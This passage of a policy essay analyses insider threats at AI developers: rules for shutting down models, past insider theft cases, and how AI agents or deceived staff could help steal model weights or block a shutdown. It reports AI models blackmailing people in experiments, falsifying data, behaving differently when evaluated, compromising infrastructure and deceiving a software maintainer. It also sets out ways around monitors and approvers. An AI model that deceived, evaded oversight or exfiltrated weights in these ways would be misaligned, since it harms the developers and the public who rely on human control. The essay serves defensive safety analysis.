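An executive order from the same month doesn't fill the gap. It sets up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models and creates no mandatory licence, which Just Security argues would need a basis in statute. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August without publishing it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it covers shutdown.

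California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers to have the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training a large model. A full shutdown would have stopped training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

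SB 53, the law California passed a year later, has no such requirement. Delaney and colleagues explain that SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight, and to follow that description. Neither law sets a minimum standard, so a developer has to follow a shutdown procedure only if its description includes one.

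SB 53 makes it harder to withhold information by requiring developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within one day if someone could soon be killed or badly hurt. But the duty begins only when someone recognises the incident, so a researcher who hides the evidence can keep the state uninformed as well.

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt AI systems used for high-risk purposes, such as hiring, with a "stop" button or something similar. This rule doesn't apply to general-purpose models as such. The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall those models from the market, but that power covers public access more clearly than internal use. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models addresses insiders more directly. Delaney and colleagues quote a passage that commits signatories to protect against insider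 threats, including "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models".

Companies' frameworks give more detail on when to stop than on who can order or carry out a stop. xAI's August 2025 framework committed it to temporarily shutting down a system if keeping it running would materially and unjustifiably increase the chance of a catastrophe. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework called for halting further development if a model reached a critical level of certain dangerous capabilities before suitable safeguards existed. Neither document states how many people must agree, how fast they must act or who takes over if they refuse.

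In 2025, Stix and colleagues proposed that each company should have a board to oversee internal deployment decisions, a team to enforce the rules, and emergency procedures agreed with governments. A separate board would give worried employees someone to go to other than the chief executive. But if a shutdown also needed the board's approval, insiders who gained control of the board could block it. It would be safer to let the board order a shutdown on its own.

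### One person to stop, several to restart

The same reasoning supports letting any one of several people stop a model, while requiring more than one to restart it. If ten people can each stop a model alone, a group that wants to prevent a shutdown must win over, deceive or lock out all ten. If restarting takes three of five named people, no one person can quietly undo the stop.

Nuclear power plants work in a similar way. One licensed operator can shut down a reactor by hand, and the plant's staff then review what happened before restarting it. The rule is based on a judgement that an unnecessary shutdown does much less harm than a missed emergency.

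For AI models, the main objection is that there would be too many unnecessary shutdowns. Suppose that each of the ten people has a one-in-five chance of recognising a real emergency, and a 2 percent chance each year of stopping the model by mistake. These figures are invented, and the results are own calculations:

| Rule for stopping | Chance of catching a real emergency | Chance of a false stop in a year |
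|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten | 89% | 18% |
| Any two of ten | 62% | 1.6% |

Requiring a second person nearly eliminates false stops, but more than triples the chance of missing an emergency, from 11 to 38 percent. If the chance of a real emergency is 1 percent a year, the one-person rule is better when a missed emergency is more than about 62 times as bad as a false stop.

Mowshowitz put Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $7.6 million an hour, so a false stop that took every model offline for two hours would cost around $15 million. The one-person rule would then pay for itself if a missed emergency cost more than about $950 million (own calculation). The theft of a frontier model's weights could plausibly cost that much, and a misaligned model running beyond anyone's control could cost far more.

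This estimate leaves out some losses and overstates others. Customers may leave a supplier whose service keeps going down, and a hospital or power company that relies on the model could suffer harm that doesn't appear in Anthropic's revenue. But many customers pay by subscription or would do their work two hours later. In June they could also switch to Anthropic's older models, and a company that keeps an older model ready can reduce the loss from every false stop.

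The two-person rule may also work better in practice than it looks in the table. Someone who spots an emergency can call a colleague and explain it, so the second person doesn't have to notice it independently. With ten minutes to spare, the difference between the rules may be small. It is largest when the colleague is asleep or is one of the people trying to keep the model running.

Sabotage is a more serious objection than honest mistakes to giving more people the power to stop a model. A disgruntled employee, a bribed contractor or someone with a stolen password could take the service down on the day of a competitor's launch. The more people who have that power, the more likely this is, just as a longer access list makes theft more likely. But if those who can restart the model are always reachable, the outage lasts only as long as it takes to reach three people and satisfy them that nothing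 is wrong. The saboteur would also probably lose their job.

Companies use AI models to monitor other AI models, so a saboteur who can shut down only the monitor could leave the monitored agents running unobserved. Letting one person shut down a monitor is safe only if doing so automatically pauses every agent it monitors.

Under the restart rule, three insiders among the five could approve a restart as soon as anyone stopped the model. If they also controlled permissions, they could take away the right to stop it again. A developer can reduce this danger by keeping the two lists separate and by preventing anyone from changing either list while a stop is in force. Staff must also be willing to stop the model. An engineer who expects to be fired for a $15 million mistake will probably ask for a second opinion first, so in practice a stop would need two people despite the one-person rule.

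The case for letting one person act alone is strongest for closing public access, ending internal use or halting a training run, because the developer can reverse all of these. Deleting the weights should require several approvals, since one mistaken or malicious deletion could destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

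## How many people took part in past insider cases

Depending on a developer's rules, a theft might require from one to four or more willing insiders. Past cases give some idea of whether groups of that size form, though the public record is small. In the table, "willing insiders" are people who had their own access and knowingly took part, according to a court, a company or prosecutors. Outsiders who received the material are not counted.

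| Case | Role and access | Willing insiders | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google (convicted) | Engineer with authorised access to data-centre designs | 1 | 19 months from first upload to discovery | Google learned that Ding was running a start-up in China |
| LLaMA, Meta, 2023 (leaker unknown) | Probably an approved outside user with a full copy | Unknown | About a week after release | The files appeared online |
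| Mistral model, 2024 (company statement) | A customer's employee with a full copy | 1 | Unknown | The files appeared online |
| ByteDance intern, 2024 (alleged) | Could alter code used in training | 1 | About two months | Internal investigation |
| OpenAI recording device, 2026 (charged) | Engineer without authority to enter the room | 1 | About two days | Staff found the device |
| Robert Hanssen, FBI (pleaded guilty) | Counterintelligence agent | 1 | 22 years, with breaks | The FBI bought a Russian file |
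| Walker ring, US Navy (convicted) | Navy staff and a defence contractor | 4 | About 17 years | An ex-wife told the FBI |
| Twitter (one convicted, one charged) | Two employees who could look up users' data | 2 | About a year | Reportedly a warning from intelligence officials |

### The two leaks of weights

Only the LLaMA and Mistral cases involved model weights. Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and sent it to researchers who applied. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, but an approved researcher is the most likely source.

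In January 2024, a compressed copy of a model from the French developer Mistral appeared on the hosting site Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access and said the model was an old one that the company had distributed quite openly.

Both developers had already given complete copies to people outside the company. Any approval rules for their own staff no longer protected those copies, so one recipient could leak them. The leaks are good evidence of what happens when many outsiders have the files, but they provide little evidence about a model whose weights stay on guarded servers.

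### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding's case is the best documented of those at AI companies, because it went to trial. Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres that train and run its large models. According to the indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), the job gave Ding authorised access to confidential information about the hardware, the software and the models that ran on them. Google restricted the most sensitive documents to employees who needed them for their work, including Ding.

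Prosecutors alleged that Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The charges did not include theft of model weights.

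Google logged certain file transfers but did not discover these uploads as they happened. It did notice another upload on 2 December 2023. Ding told an investigator that the files were evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. On 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a start-up's chief executive. It then examined its records closely and found the earlier uploads, which had been logged up to 19 months before. Ding had by then resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

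A colleague also helped Ding hide his absence from the office by scanning his badge on three days in December 2023, when Ding was in China, according to the indictment quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for the scans. The colleague would have known that the scans gave a false impression of where Ding was, but the indictment does not allege that the colleague knew about the theft. The theft didn't depend on the scans, which came seven months after the main series of uploads ended.

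In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions (The Standard, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). Economic espionage requires proof that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would. Chhabria found too little evidence of that. *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (MLex, 2026) quotes him as saying that nothing at trial tied Ding's colleagues in China to the government.

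The seven theft convictions stand. Each carried a maximum of ten years in prison, but Ding received one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution (Business Today, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*). The courts have established that one engineer stole commercial secrets with access he already had, but not that a state recruited him.

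### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's training jobs. The company later alleged that the intern, unhappy with how the team allocated resources, had written and altered code to attack those jobs in June and July. It sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). The intern reportedly denied responsibility.

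ByteDance also said that rumours of damage to more than 8,000 chips and losses of tens of millions of dollars were seriously exaggerated. If its account is right, one intern disrupted a team's work for weeks. Nobody has alleged that the intern took any weights.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, put it there, but no court has yet ruled on the allegation.

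Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the complaint. Alfozan had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, and the company concluded that he had installed the device around 28 September. It was wrapped in toilet paper and its contents were encrypted. The room had no camera at the time, but footage from elsewhere in the building allegedly showed Alfozan near the room about six times that month, although he was not authorised to use it.

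OpenAI then put a camera in the room. According to the FBI, it recorded Alfozan entering on 5 October and checking behind the television. The complaint says that on the same day he left a bag containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder in another room. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports the prosecution's claim that he had planned to fly to Riyadh with his family three days later, on one-way tickets booked by the Saudi government.

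Alfozan allegedly used OpenAI's own software for some of his preparation. According to the complaint, he repeatedly asked a productivity tool about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. AsiaOne reported that a court filing also alleges he used an AI tool for employees to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia, and to learn which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. Asking an executive's assistant the same questions might have raised suspicion. If the allegation is true, using the tool meant that fewer colleagues had a chance to notice, although his queries also became evidence.

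The motive is disputed. Prosecutors say Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried several times to recruit him for an AI project. They wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. But the complaint does not allege spying, and the only charge is intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026).

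On 19 October, Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk and objected to an offer from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles to cover all of any bail. On 24 November, Tse released him on a $1 million bond, half of it guaranteed by three friends. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes Tse's explanation: "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over.

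OpenAI fired Alfozan and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The allegations concern conversations, which one person can record without anyone's approval.

### Who noticed beforehand

Robert Hanssen spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia in three periods between 1979 and 2001, without help from any colleague. As an FBI counterintelligence agent, he could read about the bureau's Russian sources and its efforts to catch spies, and he searched its case system for signs that anyone suspected him. The FBI caught him only after paying a former Russian intelligence officer, reportedly $7 million, for a file on the then-unidentified spy.

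Other people had reason for concern long before that. Hanssen's wife found out about some of his dealings with the Soviets around 1980, and he confessed to a priest. In 1990 his brother-in-law, who also worked for the FBI, told a supervisor that Hanssen might be a spy, but the bureau did not act on the warning.

RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40 percent of cases where a court convicted someone of taking secrets out, people had noticed concerning behaviour beforehand. Nevo's claim that somebody nearby *usually* suspects something implies a share above half. The two may be compatible, since some people never tell investigators what they noticed. But the 40 percent figure could also be too high, because hindsight makes ordinary behaviour look suspicious, and cases in which somebody noticed something may be more likely to end in a conviction.

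A larger group gives colleagues more chances to notice. If the 40 percent applied separately to each member, the chance that somebody would notice at least one of them would be 64 percent for a pair and 78 percent for a group of three (own calculation). These figures probably overstate the effect, because members of a group often share colleagues. Noticing also helps only if somebody acts on the warning, which the FBI did not do in 1990.

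### How often insiders collude

Studies of insider crime disagree widely about how common groups are, partly because they cover different crimes.

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, written for nuclear security managers, cites a database in which conspiracies of several insiders made up about 10 percent of the crimes. There are too few nuclear cases to calculate a reliable rate. Only about 20 seizures of stolen plutonium or highly enriched uranium have been documented, and investigators often can't establish how the theft happened. In the cases they can explain, insiders carried out the theft or helped.

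Leonid Smirnov, one of the best-known nuclear thieves, worked alone. In 1992 Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian nuclear institute, took about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small amounts over several months, keeping each within the losses that the plant considered normal. Police found the uranium by chance when they stopped him with neighbours who were suspected of another theft. Conspiracies are the minority in this field, but they do happen. Russia's security service said that in 1998 it had stopped a group of insiders at a nuclear weapons facility from stealing 18.5 kilograms of nuclear material.

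In companies, how often insiders have accomplices seems to depend heavily on the crime. A 2012 study by CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, covered 80 fraud cases in the US financial sector, 67 of them committed by insiders. Most did not involve collusion, and insiders who did collude usually worked with somebody outside the company. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reviewed 1,921 cases of workplace fraud from around the world for its 2024 report, and about half involved more than one perpetrator. The median loss caused by groups of three or more was several times that caused by people acting alone.

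The rate in the second study is probably high partly because many companies have one employee request a payment and another approve it. An employee who wants to steal then has to deceive or recruit the approver. Some of the perpetrators were outsiders, such as suppliers, so the share of cases with two or more insiders was probably lower. Workplace fraud is still the closest large body of evidence on crimes that often have to get past a second person, and it doesn't suggest that willing partners are rare. But recruiting a partner is easier for fraud than for a single theft of weights, because fraudsters can share the proceeds and may work together for years.

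### Why single thieves dominate the record

Most of the insiders in the table acted alone, but they had little reason to recruit an accomplice, who could have become a witness against them. Ding and Hanssen, for example, could already read the files they took. We therefore can't tell from these cases how many insiders would have given up if the system had required a second person, and how many would have found one.

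The AI cases are also too few to establish how often insiders act in groups. In each of the four cases with an identified person or a described role, only one willing insider is known. If a quarter of all such cases involved groups, there would still be a 32 percent chance that four cases all involved a single insider. If half did, the chance would be 6 percent (own calculations, treating the cases as a random sample).

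The known cases are not a random sample, because only detected cases can be counted. A group may be easier to catch than a single insider, since any member can confess or make a mistake, or harder to catch if it includes the person who reads the alerts. Suppose that groups make up 10 percent of detected cases. If a group is twice as likely to be caught as a single insider, groups make up about 5 percent of all cases; if it is half as likely, they make up about 18 percent (own calculation). Nobody knows which is closer. Even single insiders can go unnoticed for a long time, as Ding did for 19 months and Hanssen for 22 years, so there are probably others whom nobody has caught.

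Documents are also far easier to move than weights. Assuming 100 kilobytes a page, Ding's 2,000 pages would come to about 200 megabytes, a ten-thousandth the size of a two-terabyte model (own calculation). A limit on outgoing data that makes it hard for one person to steal weights might not have slowed Ding at all.

In one of the few group cases, John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union around the end of 1967. As he prepared to leave the Navy, he needed somebody who still had access, so he recruited a friend, and later his brother and his son. The ring lasted until 1985, when the FBI arrested Walker after a tip from his former wife. Walker already had close ties to all three recruits, but a recruiter who needs two particular approvers at an AI company would seldom have such ties to both.

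The Twitter case involved two insiders, but they didn't need to cooperate because each could look up accounts alone. The Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot* accuses Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah of passing users' private information to Saudi officials. Abouammo left Twitter in May 2015, the month Alzabarah's alleged searches began, so Alzabarah was more a replacement than a partner. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. Alzabarah left the United States before the FBI could arrest him, and the allegations against him remain untested in court.

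The most telling case of a rule that really did require two people is the 2004 robbery of Northern Bank in Belfast, whose vault took two officials to open. A gang held both men's families hostage, and the officials helped it remove about £26.5 million. The gang only had to learn which two officials could open the vault and threaten them on the same night, so it didn't need to find two corrupt employees.

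No public case involves insiders blocking the shutdown of an AI model, so the estimates for that rest on company structures and arithmetic alone.

The second person may also not know what they are helping with. When Edward Snowden, a contractor, took documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), a civilian colleague had entered a password on Snowden's computer at his request. According to a 2014 NSA memo, the colleague did not know that Snowden meant to disclose anything. After the leaks, the agency introduced a two-person rule for its system administrators. The rule would have made Snowden's theft harder, but somebody willing to enter a password for a colleague might approve a colleague's request without checking it.

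## How AI agents and deceived staff reduce the number of willing insiders needed

Snowden's colleague helped with a leak without being a willing insider. An AI agent, a model that carries out a series of actions on a computer with little supervision, can do other parts of the work. It may have its own credentials, write code and prepare the evidence people use to make decisions. Counting only the colluding humans can therefore overstate how hard it is to steal weights or block a shutdown.

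Under a strict reading of RAND's SL3, making an official copy of the weights takes four people: two approvers, a security reviewer and someone to do the copying. The table shows how many of them would have to be willing insiders if an agent or a deceived colleague took some of these roles (own calculation).

| Who fills the four roles | Willing insiders |
|---|---|
| Four people who all know the purpose | 4 |
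| An agent makes the copy; the other three know the purpose | 3 |
| An agent makes the copy; two of the three know | 2 |
| An agent makes the copy; one of the three knows | 1 |
| An agent makes the copy; none of the three knows | 0 |

The company collects the same two approvals and one security review in every row. In the last row, either the agent is misaligned or an outsider controls it. In the three rows above, the agent could be following a dishonest employee's instructions. The copy would still have to leave the company, and a careful developer would not let any agent make such a copy.

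### How much of the work agents now do

Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's amended filing for its share sale. Engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the filing. Claude's share had been over 80 percent in May and in the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. *When AI builds itself* also notes that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity.

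A second measure of how much judgement Anthropic delegates to Claude is the share of the company's research and development that Claude leads. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that this share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general request, with people supervising.

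OpenAI's November figures count tasks that agents finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates:

| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Pistillo and colleagues report that by November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, up from 3.1 in mid-August.

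People still make the largest decisions. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), they also set research priorities, and high-level planning is a minimal share of agents' output. However, people increasingly make these decisions using code, test results and summaries from agents.

### Writing code does not give an agent the weights

An AI agent can write most of a company's code without having permission to copy model weights. It may only be allowed to propose changes, which take effect after somebody else approves them.

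Running a model doesn't give it access to its own weights. A systems administrator commenting on the forum post *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* explained that a developer can separate the machines that run a model from the tools the model may use. The servers read the weights to produce the agent's answers, but the agent doesn't need more access to the file than a customer has. On an isolated network, a person would also have to carry a storage device holding the weights out of the room.

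Some code matters much more than the rest, though, because it loads the weights or checks permissions. OpenAI's agents succeeded on only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models, which is probably the work in its figures closest to the weights, but on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. Monitoring may give an agent no access to the weights, but it lets the agent influence whether anyone halts a run, because a researcher who relies on the agent's report may never see the result that would have led them to stop.

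Agents have also obtained access that nobody meant to give them. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down a service used for training and restored it with significant extra restrictions. A company's list of granted permissions may therefore understate what its agents can reach.

### Should insider rules apply to models?

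Apollo Research argued in a June 2026 memorandum that the US government should treat models in sensitive roles as insider risks. It noted that models now have authorised access to government systems, including classified networks. In experiments, models have sabotaged work, disclosed information without permission and tried to copy their own weights. But most existing rules define an insider as a person or as "personnel", so the programmes that vet and monitor staff may not cover models.

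The memorandum recommends testing each model in the setting where it will work and monitoring it continuously. An agency would also specify which behaviour disqualifies a model from access and have a procedure for promptly withdrawing it. Apollo Research acknowledges that misbehaviour in artificial tests may not carry over to real use.

These measures also make sense for AI developers, whose agents work much closer to the weights than a government agency's do. But the memorandum exaggerates when it calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Models differ from employees in ways that affect how many approvals a rule really requires.

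Unlike human staff, many AI agents may be copies of the same model. Another commenter on the forum post observed that an accountant and an electrician would struggle to agree on a scheme against their client, but would find it much easier if they shared a brain. Two copies of one model should therefore count as a single approver, and a developer that lets one copy write a change and another approve it is not meeting its two-party rule.

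An employee who tests the company's defences risks dismissal or arrest, and so gets few attempts. An AI agent has no career to lose. The company can retrain or withdraw the model, but this affects every copy. Dismissing one of 100 programmers removes 1 percent of the team, whereas withdrawing a model that 100 agents share stops all of them, so a company may hesitate to withdraw it over one suspicious incident.

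An IT worker rejected comparing AI to insiders, arguing that AI is a tool like a script and has no intentions. But insider rules already cover people who do harm by accident, so they can apply to a model whether or not it has intentions. A narrower and stronger objection is that a company can control its software more tightly than its staff.

### If one or two overseers are dishonest

AI control, the study of how to use a possibly misaligned model safely, usually treats human overseers as honest but scarce. According to the forum post, agents need broad access like employees, but outnumber their overseers like customers. Two-person approval and code review both use up human labour.

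It is reasonable to assume that most employees are honest, but a long list of overseers may include someone who isn't. The effect of one dishonest overseer depends on their job. An administrator who can change permissions without anyone else's approval may not need an AI agent. Under a two-person rule, a dishonest approver still needs a second signature, but an agent can help by preparing a request that looks routine. If both approvers are dishonest, they don't have to deceive anyone, and the agent only supplies technical skill.

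An executive who wanted to restart a model would normally need a cooperative engineer, but could do it alone with an AI agent that holds the right credentials. Even an agent that isn't misaligned would be enough if it simply obeys authorised staff. Delaney and colleagues advise companies to tell regulators how many people can use versions of a model with reduced safety filters, which are less likely to refuse requests.

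Agents can also reduce the number of staff accounts a thief has to control. Under RAND's example of a monthly quota, a thief with nine accounts could remove 100 GB in a year. If a developer gave each agent its own quota, a researcher in charge of nine agents could remove as much data as nine people. Each person should therefore have a single quota covering all the accounts they control, including their agents' accounts.

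The number of willing people needed to block a shutdown can fall to zero. In the imaginary company described earlier, one researcher could conceal a problem by withholding the transcripts that monitors had flagged. At Anthropic, automated filters and AI-written summaries help determine what the human reviewers see. If a summary leaves out the important part, an honest reviewer has nothing to report. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic did not run extensive evaluations of the summarising and human review steps. Such an omission removes only one route to a shutdown, because someone might still notice the problem another way.

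Deceived staff are less dependable than willing insiders. An engineer who is tricked into restarting a model may stop it again after learning the truth, and can tell investigators who requested the restart. This matters less for theft, because the weights may already be gone by then. Deceived staff are more useful for stealing a model or delaying a shutdown by a few hours than for keeping a model running for weeks despite objections.

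Agents may also make a dishonest employee harder to notice. An Anthropic employee said that before agents, staff relied on small favours from each other, and each request for help created "a little mutual awareness". At OpenAI, fewer researchers now ask colleagues for technical support, and one team has stopped holding office hours. As a result, fewer people know what a colleague is working on. The company may still have a record of what the employee asked the agent, as OpenAI allegedly had in the case of the hidden recorder.

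An agent can also make theft harder. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks code changes for bugs and security flaws before they take effect, so two dishonest engineers would also have to get past the reviewer. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service, though deliberately hidden flaws may be harder to find.

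Delaney and colleagues want companies to make separate safety arguments about misbehaving models and human insiders. Both arguments could be right without covering a model and an insider acting together. An agent that can copy the weights but can't get approval may be safe on its own, as may an employee who can approve a copy but can't make one, yet together they may be able to steal the weights. A company should therefore also work out what its least trustworthy employee could do with its most privileged agent.

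### When two approvers rely on the same advice

Two honest approvers can make the same mistake if both read the same AI-written summary. Let *p* be the chance that each of them wrongly approves a harmful request, and let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error tells us nothing about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together. The chance that both approve is

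*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the chance that two independent approvers both err, and the second is the extra risk from correlated errors. If both approvers follow the same summary in a share ρ of cases and judge independently in the rest, they both err with probability ρ*p* + (1 − ρ)*p*², which is the same formula rearranged.

If each approver errs 10 percent of the time, the results are as follows (own calculations, with the last two columns based on the shared-summary picture):

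| Correlation | Both of two approvers err | All of three approvers err | At least one of 20 harmful requests gets past two approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 5.05% | 68% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 88% |

If the approvers' errors are independent, adding a second approver cuts the risk tenfold. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a second approver cuts the risk by less than half, and a third adds almost nothing. At a correlation of 1, the second approver adds no protection, just as if one of the two were dishonest and always signed.

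The last column assumes that the 20 requests are independent and that a rejection doesn't lead to an investigation. When a human insider makes the request, a rejection often would lead to one. A company loses this protection if it treats an agent's rejected request as an ordinary software error and lets the agent try again.

The 10 percent error rate is an assumption, and may be too low when an agent is trying to mislead people. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which participants chose the option their AI agent was covertly promoting 86 percent of the time. If two approvers each erred that often, both would approve about 74 percent of harmful requests, even if their errors were independent (own calculation). That figure is probably far too high for requests to copy weights, because some participants may have preferred the promoted option anyway, and a request to copy a frontier model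 should attract more suspicion than an ordinary choice.

### Why agents may be easier to control than people

A company can log every command an agent runs, but it can't log an employee's conversations outside work. It can also grant an agent access to one file for one task and withdraw that access minutes later. One commenter on the forum post wrote that a person made to ask permission 1,000 times in a row would quit, but an agent wouldn't. Another guessed that companies could get at least 80 percent of the benefit from agents with no more than 20 percent of the access. The post itself contains a less optimistic prediction, that agents will need wide access to do an engineer's job.

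Logs help only if somebody acts on them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people at Anthropic review at most about 0.0001 percent of agent activity, with automated monitors checking much of the rest. Those monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A one-gigabit-per-second connection with no output cap could move about 1.1 terabytes in that time (own calculation).

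Companies could also test their approvers. US airport security similarly tests screeners by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray displays. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how often staff reject deliberately flawed proposals from agents, and found no published test of the people who review what AI monitors flag. A company could send each flawed request to two approvers separately and count how often both accept it. If each approver wrongly accepted 10 percent of flawed requests, both would accept about two out of 200 if their errors were independent, and about 11 if the correlation between their errors were 0.5 (own calculation).

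The approvers could use different models to reduce the correlation. This probably helps less than it seems to, because models from different companies are trained on much of the same data, and both models may be given evidence that the same agent prepared. It would be safer for one approver to use no AI and check the original records.

An approver working without AI might make more mistakes than one using it, but pairing the two could still be safer than using two AI-aided approvers. If two AI-aided approvers each err 10 percent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, replacing one with an unaided approver whose errors are independent of the other's makes it less likely that both err, as long as the unaided approver errs less than 55 percent of the time (own calculation). No developer could have an unaided person review all the code its agents write, but it could require one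 for requests to copy the full weights, change the approval rules or restart a model after an emergency stop, because these should be rare.

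## Whether a misaligned model could find and win over pivotal insiders

Some routes to stealing weights or blocking a shutdown still need a person who knows what they are doing, even if agents and deceived colleagues do the rest. A misaligned model could recruit that person only if five conditions all held:

- The model wants to, meaning that it pursues a goal that human help would serve and will seek that help.
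- It can learn who holds the necessary access.
- It can reach those people.
- It can persuade or pressure them.
- Nobody reports the attempt in time to stop it.

The chance of success is the product of five probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. If each is 50 percent, the product is about 3 percent, and if each is 80 percent, it is about 33 percent (own calculation, with invented figures). Such products can mislead, because a long enough list of conditions makes almost anything look unlikely. People may also forget that meeting one condition can make later ones more likely. For example, a model that can work out who controls the weights is probably also persuasive. And a company that runs thousands of agents gives them many chances to try. But the list shows where a developer can intervene, since one failed condition stops the attempt.

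### Would a model try?

The best-known early evidence comes from experiments Anthropic published in 2025. Anthropic placed models from several developers in a fictional company and let them read its email, which revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair, and the highest blackmail rate for any model was 96 percent.

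The experiment supplied the target, the secret and a way to send the threat, so it tested only whether a model would use them. Anthropic had also deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. It said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

Later models have been much less prone to dishonesty and sabotage in some tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes a simulated research task set by Apollo Research. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. The task did not involve blackmail, so these results can only be compared indirectly with those from 2025.

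Astra may also have behaved well because it recognised the tests. In Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41 percent of samples at one setting and 51 percent at a higher one. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. The news site Transformer quotes a safety researcher who thought that such sharp drops in misbehaviour suggested "papering over specific problems" rather than a change in underlying motives. Even if the improvement is real, it is weak evidence about behaviour that nobody tested, such as recruiting a colleague.

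In July 2026, a model tried to win over a real person during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* says it ran a difficult cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and that in ten of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent used deception to try to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

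Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. But AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI noted that the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted the same way with correct instructions.

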